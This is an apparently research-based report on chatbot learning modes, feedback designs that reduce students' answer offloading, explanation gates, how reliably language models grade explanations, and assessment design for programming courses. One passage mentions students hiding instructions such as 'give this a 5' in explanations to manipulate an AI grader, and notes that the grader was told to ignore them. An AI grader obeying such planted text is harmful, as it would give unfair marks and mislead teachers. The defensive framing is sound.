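OpenAI's Study Mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's Learning Mode are chatbot modes that give hints and ask questions instead of simply answering. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), Study Mode runs on custom instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other education experts. It is therefore the same chatbot with different instructions, much like the hint tutor in mathematics.

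Instructions don't always keep a chatbot from giving away the answer. *TeachLM* (2025) reports on dozens of conversations with the three modes, which sometimes gave away answers, handled confusion badly and asked multiple-choice questions where open ones would have been better. These tests were informal, and the companies have since replaced the models, so current versions may behave differently.

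In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* reported that nobody had systematically evaluated Study Mode or Guided Learning in live classrooms. Google and OpenAI have since published results from randomized trials, but neither trial was in programming.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older, of whom 1,423 were included in the analysis, according to Contractor and Reyes. Students worked in pairs, sharing a device, on lessons their teachers had designed. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

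The Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of the conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages.

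Students who began the trial with stronger mathematics gained more. The estimated effect was about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, but only about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below it. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar divide among people learning Python with ChatGPT. Guiding questions may be of little use to students who don't know enough to answer them, though Google and Fab AI also suspect that some of the weaker students had trouble reading or using a computer.

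OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Two groups used different versions of Study Mode, while a control group studied with ordinary web searches and videos. Students offered Study Mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but their neuroscience results were indistinguishable from the control group's. OpenAI reports that technical problems reduced some students' study time in neuroscience.

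The two companies were testing their own products, but the bigger limitation for this question is that neither trial included a group using an ordinary chatbot. The gains could have come from the guiding questions or from having any chatbot at all. In Sierra Leone, they could also have come from working in pairs on specially designed lessons, or from the teachers, whose contribution Google and Fab AI themselves stress. Contractor and Reyes's own experiment found a gain of similar size from ordinary ChatGPT, so the gains shouldn't be credited to the learning mode without a direct comparison.

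### Changing how learners use an ordinary chatbot

Teachers can also leave the chatbot as it is and try to change how students use it. Teaching students in advance to ask better questions may not be enough. In Xiao and colleagues' programming course, even a long lesson on writing prompts made no clear difference to final exam results.

Advice that responds to what a learner has just done might work better than a single lesson at the start. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 in a preregistered online experiment with 704 British adults. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if asked.

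After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which was meant to make them think about their own learning. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. In a reward condition, other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary value.

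| | People | Practice problems with a request for the complete answer | Unassisted test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compared everyone who received feedback with everyone who had AI but no feedback. The first outcome was asking for the complete answer, which the researchers call answer offloading. This is a clear case of cognitive outsourcing, since the participants were there to practise solving fractions. Feedback reduced the odds of answer offloading by about half (odds ratio 0.47). On average, the share of problems on which participants asked for the complete answer fell from about 16% to 12%, or by less than half a problem per person. The effect looks larger as an odds ratio because that estimates the change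 for a given person, and people differed enormously in how often they asked for answers.

The second outcome was the unassisted score. Feedback raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51), and the average score rose from about 60% to 66%, which is a third of a problem out of six. Participants with feedback did about as well as those without AI. The AI-only group didn't score significantly lower than the no-AI group, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback repaired a loss caused by AI.

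Both effects are only just significant. The researchers had decided in advance to test only for an improvement, and these one-sided tests gave p-values of .026 and .030. Two-sided tests would have put both slightly above .05. A preregistered one-sided test is legitimate, but results this close to the threshold need replication.

Feedback may also have raised scores in some way other than by reducing requests for answers. People who requested more answers did worse on the test, but they chose how many to request and were less confident to begin with. Even if the association were entirely causal, a drop of 5 percentage points in answer requests would raise the odds of solving a test problem by only about 21%, well short of the observed 51%. The rest could be chance, or feedback may have led participants to think harder about the problems they were already solving themselves.

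Feedback did seem to reduce repeated delegation. About 38% of the feedback group asked for at least one complete answer, almost the same share as in the AI-only group. But after asking for one, participants without feedback asked again on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with feedback. In chat logs from programming courses, students who became passive also tended to stay passive, so it would be useful to test this effect with code. However, participants who received feedback were no better at predicting their own scores, so feedback doesn't seem to have corrected the misjudgement that leads learners to delegate too much.

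The reward instead cut participants' overall use of the assistant, and if anything they asked for less guidance too. It didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or raise test scores. The reward group reported the most mental effort of the five groups, both in practice and on the test, yet had the lowest average score. Making learners work harder is evidently not enough if they also give up help they could have learned from. A monetary reward might have worked differently.

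As in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, the participants were mostly refreshing an old skill. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the assistant didn't give solutions unless asked, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever requested one. Feedback might have more to correct when a chatbot returns a finished program to anyone who pastes in the exercise, but a student who already has the program may have less reason to read the feedback.

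### Reflective prompts that students don't act on

Some designs leave so much of the thinking to novices that they don't do it. Fan's example is the trial in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025), in which students revised their work less after purely reflective prompts. The 329 students were taking an introductory design and programming course at the University of Queensland, but they wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than programs. They got AI-generated feedback on their drafts.

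One draft question was about CSS media queries, which let a web page adapt to the size of a screen. Directive feedback on it gave a new wording for the question and a more plausible wrong answer. Reflective feedback included the question, "Could slight rewording enhance clarity for those unfamiliar with media queries?" A third group got both specific suggestions and questions like this one.

Students revised most often after the mixed feedback, at a rate of 27.5% according to Fan, and least often after the purely reflective feedback. A likely explanation is that a novice who can't see what is wrong with a question can't do much with a prompt to reconsider it. But a student can also act on directive feedback by pasting in the suggested wording, so a revision doesn't prove that the student thought about the change. The finished materials were of similar quality in all three groups, and students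 were equally confident in them. Alsaiari and colleagues didn't test what students had learned.

*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a later study of feedback on student-written materials, suggests that what students are required to do with feedback also matters. When students only received feedback, they moved to the next stage without editing their work 79% of the time. When the software had them choose which suggestions to act on, they made about 0.6 more revisions per item than students for whom AI help was optional. The students with optional help rarely opened it, going directly to it from only 1% of their drafts.

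## Keeping an explanation requirement working in a real course

Students who skip optional feedback may also look for the quickest way through a compulsory explanation. Sankaranarayanan's participants used the gate in a single monitored session. Students in a course would use it every week, often at home with an ordinary chatbot open in another window, and they could lose marks as well as time if the model assessed an explanation wrongly.

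### Explaining without understanding

A student could explain the averaging function by merely restating its code: "It checks if the length is zero and returns None. Otherwise it divides the sum by the length." Restatements like this made up 62% of the explanations that Sankaranarayanan's gate rejected, or roughly 150 out of 240 if every stop ended in a pass.

The gate caught those 150 explanations, so the figure doesn't show how many similar ones got through. The figure is also hard to check, because VibeCheck stored the length of each explanation but not its text, and the paper doesn't say how Sankaranarayanan classified the explanations. One gated participant, P-55, wrote mostly tautologies, still built a program that scored 82%, and then failed to repair it.

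VibeCheck asked much the same question at every stop, so a student could learn a formula for answering it. Paraphrasing the code is less help with a question about a specific case, such as "What would happen to an empty list if you removed the check?", because the answer doesn't appear in the code. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed generating questions from each student's own program once it passes its tests. Their paper, *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, is a discussion paper and doesn't report a trial.

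A student can paste even a good question into a second chatbot along with the code. The reply would probably pass, because chatbots are good at stating causes and effects and the grader has only the text to go on. VibeCheck's grader was told to ignore any instructions hidden in an explanation, such as "give this a 5", but that doesn't guard against a sensible answer the student didn't write. None of the studies here measured how often students submit such answers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, though, about a third of the no-AI group used AI against the rules, with no course grade at stake.

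Blocking paste would help only a little, since students can retype three sentences in a minute. A safer remedy is to treat the written explanation as practice, give it few marks, and test understanding separately.

### Checks that are harder to fake

Mahmoud suggests several kinds of evidence that a student understands a program, including explaining it orally, tracing the code and changing the program when asked some time later. In an oral check, if a student says the function returns `None` for an empty list, the examiner can ask what the rest of the program does with that `None`. A student who has memorised a chatbot's explanation has to go beyond it to answer.

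Code tracing has right and wrong answers, so nobody has to interpret the student's wording. Tracing can expose a student who has learned what a function is for but can't follow how it works, but it can miss a student who follows every line without seeing the function's purpose.

A small change tests whether the student can use what they know. Suppose the averaging function now has to ignore negative numbers, and a student produces this:

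```
def average(numbers):
    kept = [n for n in numbers if n >= 0]
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return None
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

This works on most lists but crashes on a list of -2 and -5, because the check is on the original list, which has two numbers, and the filtered list has none. A student who understood the check would have applied it to `kept`, but the student who wrote this may well have passed a gate by correctly explaining that the check prevents division by zero.

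All three checks need supervision, and oral ones also need an examiner's time. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), teaching assistants have run oral exams in courses with hundreds of students, and students' stress fell after the first exam. But staff hours grow with enrolment, and the exams are consistent only if examiners follow a script.

A model can examine students instead. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) used one with 247 students in an operating systems course. Each student had a 16-minute typed conversation with the model and answered three questions about specific lines of their program. The model adjusted the difficulty to the answers. A second model reviewed the code without seeing the conversation. A third graded the answers without direct access to the code, so a polished program couldn't directly raise the mark for understanding.

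Students' average oral scores correlated with their overall grades at 0.47, about as strongly as grades from ordinary programming courses did. Scores for code quality showed no such relationship. This suggests that the conversations measured something the code didn't, but oral scores account for only about 22% of the variation in overall grades, which also reflect diligence and writing skill. A student could also pass the questions to another chatbot unless somebody supervises the conversation.

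There is still little research on this kind of check. Oertel and colleagues looked through a survey of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves, although computing educators have studied such questions separately.

### How reliably models grade explanations

Sankaranarayanan adjusted the gate's grading scale with help from a learning designer but does not report how often the grader agreed with a person. The closest evidence comes from *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether GPT-4o could help tell an explanation of a function's purpose from a line-by-line restatement. The study used descriptions of eight short functions from a first-year course with 841 participating students. The model matched each part of a description to the lines of code it described. A description that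 split into several parts counted as a restatement.

This method agreed with the researchers' own classification 81% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with human classifications 81% of the time. Its kappa was 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Two researchers who classified the same answers reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 on the two questions where they compared their work. If 200 students each wrote one explanation a week, and the model's agreement rate stayed the same, a person would classify about 38 of them differently from the model each week.

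Even that figure may be too high for a new exercise. Agreement was only 68% until the researchers stopped counting descriptions of a function's first line as separate parts, a correction they made after seeing the results. The method also doesn't test quite what a gate should, because a student can describe a function's purpose well without explaining why the code handles a case as it does. For example, "It returns the average, or None for an empty list" leaves out why the empty list needs special treatment.

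An earlier method has a model write code from the student's explanation and then tests that code. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) found that the method agreed moderately with human graders but was too lenient with line-by-line descriptions. It would probably pass the paraphrase of the averaging function, because the paraphrase contains everything a model needs to rebuild the function.

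Models can also look for what an explanation leaves out. In *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?*, Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did this better than two open models when all three were only prompted, and that further training on examples helped. But they made the faulty explanations themselves, for instance by deleting two sentences from an expert's text, which leaves much tidier writing than a confused student would produce.

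The 2026 figures come from less similar tasks. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model and human raters judged feedback on students' explanations, not the explanations themselves. The model agreed with the humans about 70% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another about 80% of the time. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o with four people on ten physics answers. They agreed closely on clearly good and clearly bad answers, but on the three in between, even the people hardly agreed with each other (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Three answers are weak evidence, but a gate's pass mark has to separate borderline answers like these.

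Studies of models grading whole programs suggest two precautions. The first is to compare model and human marks for the same answers, because two graders can produce similar distributions while disagreeing about which students did well. In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) found no correlation between a model's marks and human marks on 79 submissions, though they took some reassurance from the similar distributions. The second is to use a person rather than a second model for this comparison, because models agreed with one another far more than with teachers in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025). The person should mark the sample without seeing the model's verdict and should include explanations that passed, because students rarely appeal against a pass.

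### What a wrong verdict costs

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, estimated how grading mistakes affect learning. They analysed data from 65 students in an introductory Python course. The students explained short pieces of code, saw a verdict and model answers, and later explained slightly altered versions of the code. The researchers had some questions pass every answer and others fail every answer, so that more students would encounter a grading mistake.

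| First explanation | Later success if marked correctly | Later success if marked incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, online survey | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Wrong, interview | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Right, online survey | 67.0% | 36.3% |
| Right, interview | 67.1% | 61.7% (no clear difference) |

A false pass did harm in both settings, mainly because students didn't notice it. In the survey, students recognised a wrong answer about 75% of the time when the grader marked it wrong, but only 20% of the time when the grader marked it right. They also spent less time on the feedback after a false pass. Of the 91 later answers that were wrong after a false pass, 55 repeated the original mistake or added to it.

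False rejections seem to have harmed students' wording more than their understanding. In 22 of the 23 cases where a student's next answer after a false rejection was wrong, the student still understood the code but described it too vaguely or broke another of the course's rules for answers. The survey estimate rests on only 19 false rejections. Students also weren't randomly assigned to write right or wrong answers, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between students.

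A false rejection at a gate also keeps a student from using code they understand, and several in a row would give them good reason to leave. A course could let the student continue after two rejections and flag the explanation for staff. It could also limit the harm from false passes by showing a model explanation after every pass and asking the student to name one difference from their own. Interviewees had to talk about the feedback, which may be why mistakes harmed them less.

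### Students writing in a second language

A student can understand why the function checks for an empty list but struggle to explain it in English. In Li and colleagues' course, an explanation had to be unambiguous to pass, which is harder to achieve in a second language. Smith and colleagues' 81% figure is for all students combined, so we can't tell from it whether a model misjudges second-language writers more often.

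One remedy is to let students explain in their strongest language. Smith and colleagues cite early evidence that grading by code generation can work in several languages, and Sarne and colleagues ran their examination in two. Staff who know the language should still check a sample. They should also compare how often each language group has explanations rejected that a person judged correct, because a difference in overall pass rates could come from differences in programming skill. In an oral check, students can point to a line or change it instead of searching for the word, and tracing code requires even less language.

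### Leaving the restricted tool

VibeCheck treated any sudden insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as probably AI-generated and sent it to the gate, so students couldn't avoid the gate by pasting code from another chatbot. But a student at home can avoid it by using a different editor.

Half of the students in Kapoor and colleagues' course switched off their assistant's guardrails when they could. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, describe another study in which pupils whose tutor only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to use it. A student who mainly wants a grade has good reason to avoid a restricted tool if it takes longer and homework earns the same marks either way.

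Graded work without AI changes that choice. In autumn 2025, a second programming course at Virginia Tech reduced programming assignments from 45% to 25% of the grade and raised supervised tests from 35% to 55%, according to Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*. Suppose one student gets full marks on assignments by pasting and 40% on the tests, while another works through the assignments, gets 85% on them and 75% on the tests. Their totals from these two parts would be:

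- **Old weights:** 45 + 14 = 59 for the first student, and 38.25 + 26.25 = 64.5 for the second.
- **New weights:** 25 + 22 = 47 for the first student, and 21.25 + 41.25 = 62.5 for the second.

The advantage of doing the work grows from 5.5 points to 15.5, without anyone having to detect AI use. But students have to discover this early enough to change their habits, so a single exam at the end would come too late. Ellis and colleagues had the impression that some students took assignments more seriously after the first test, and they want to test earlier and more often.

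### When to relax the requirement

The expertise reversal effect is a reason to relax the requirement eventually. A student who has written many empty-list checks gains little from explaining another one and could spend the time on a harder part of the program.

Fading means reducing support or requirements as a learner improves. Fading an explanation requirement topic by topic makes more sense than fading it on a fixed date, because a student may be fluent with lists but still struggle with files. A teacher could reasonably stop requiring explanations for a topic once the student has made a correct change without AI in two different weeks, and require them again after a failure. No study in this report has tested such a rule. The EPFL students' behaviour after their form was removed suggests that teachers shouldn't assume a good habit will last without checks.

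The most relevant work from 2026 studied reducing a tutor's help as learners progress, rather than reducing an explanation requirement. Hou and colleagues' tutor, CoMeT, asks about one decision in the program at a time, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If the learner doesn't resolve it, the tutor gives a hint and then an example from a similar problem. After three unsuccessful attempts, it makes the decision itself. When the learner makes progress, it returns to the lightest level of help. In the experiment, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, one with CoMeT, one with a tutor that built whatever they asked for, and one with a tutor that mostly asked questions.

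| | Builds on request | Only asks questions | Escalates and fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration (out of 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions with a request to build | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete programs written in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Learners reported about as much effort as with the question-only tutor, but less frustration. The fading tutor and the tutor that built on request wrote complete programs in the chat about equally often. Hou and colleagues report that the fading tutor gave away the full answer in only 6.1% of sessions, compared with 59.5% for the tutor that built on request, but this comparison is misleading because they counted only last-resort concessions for the fading tutor and any complete program for the other.

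The experiment also looked at what a learner has to do before a tutor can safely reduce its help. When learners wrote about the wrong decision, the tutor later had to settle 65% of the decisions still open, compared with 30% when they gave a full explanation and 20% when they merely said they were fine. Hou and colleagues conclude that addressing the right decision matters more than how much a reply explains. But learners who say they are fine may just stop asking, so needing less help isn't evidence that they understood. The experiment didn't test learners without assistance, and the analysis included only people who had completed all three tasks.

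An explanation gate could still limit attempts in the same way. Learners resolved the difficulty after 37% of first questions but only 22% of third questions, so requiring repeated attempts would probably help little.

### Courses that combine several checks

*Document, Verify, Explain* (Rivera and Shah, 2026), a paper from the FLAIRS artificial intelligence conference, presents a framework that combines many of these checks. In a beginner lab on loops, students first solved a problem by hand, then worked on harder ones with a chatbot. They logged which suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected, recorded their test cases, and signed a statement taking responsibility for the code. In a short oral walkthrough, they explained their loops, showed how they had found and fixed an AI error, and changed the program while the instructor asked questions.

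Rivera and Shah studied an advanced course in which students also wrote reflective essays. The pilot had five students and the revised version had seven. They report better understanding and less work policing AI use, but they had no comparison group and didn't measure staff time. Students averaged 4.3 out of 5 for documenting their AI use, but this score measures how well they kept logs rather than how much they learned. The claim that the framework scales to large courses is untested.

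The Virginia Tech course was much larger, with 442 students, three instructors and 18 teaching assistants. Students could use chatbots but had to declare how they used them, and they wrote reflections on their problem solving in weeks 4, 8 and 13. The supervised tests were multiple choice, with questions closely tied to the programming assignments. Students could retake each test a week later. Preparing enough questions for the retakes took work over the summer, because generating variations wasn't reliable without oversight.

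Visits to office hours rose from about 2.4 per student in the previous semester to 3.1. Ellis and colleagues say they can't attribute the changes they saw to the new design. Students had to come to office hours to look through their tests, which could explain the rise by itself. Both reports are useful accounts of how to organise such a course, but neither measured whether the combination improved learning.

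### A weekly assignment for 200 students

This invented assignment, for a week on lists, combines the checks while keeping the workload manageable. Students write a program that reports the average of a day's temperature readings.

1. At home, students may use any chatbot. They submit the program, two test cases, and a short log of one suggestion they accepted, changed or rejected, why, and what they would do differently next time.
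2. They answer one question about their code in their own words, such as what would happen if the day had no readings. A model gives feedback. After two rejections, students can continue, and staff look at the answer later. This part earns few marks.
3. In a supervised lab without AI, everyone has 15 minutes to trace a short function and change their program to ignore readings of -999, which mean the sensor failed. One automatic test uses a day when every reading failed. This part earns most of the marks.
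4. During the lab, 50 of the 200 students have a five-minute conversation about their program and log. Forty come from a rota, and staff pick ten at random from the rest, so nobody can be sure of being left out.

| Staff work each week | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and trying out the tasks | | 2 |
| Supervising the lab test | 10 groups × 15 min | 2.5 |
| Oral checks, with a minute between students | 50 × 6 min | 5 |
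| Marking a sample of explanations | 40 × 1.5 min | 1 |
| Flagged explanations and appeals | 20 × 3 min | 1 |
| Agreeing on standards | 4 staff × 15 min | 1 |
| Total | | 12.5 |

These times are estimates, and the first few weeks would probably take longer. The total is just under four minutes per student. With Virginia Tech's ratio of teaching assistants to students, the course would have about eight assistants, and each would spend roughly an hour and a half a week on the assignment. Giving all 200 students an oral check every week would raise the total to 27.5 hours. If staff held a 16-minute conversation with every student, like those in Sarne and colleagues' course, the conversations alone would take 53 hours. A course with fewer staff should cut the oral checks first, because the lab test covers every student with two and a half hours of supervision.
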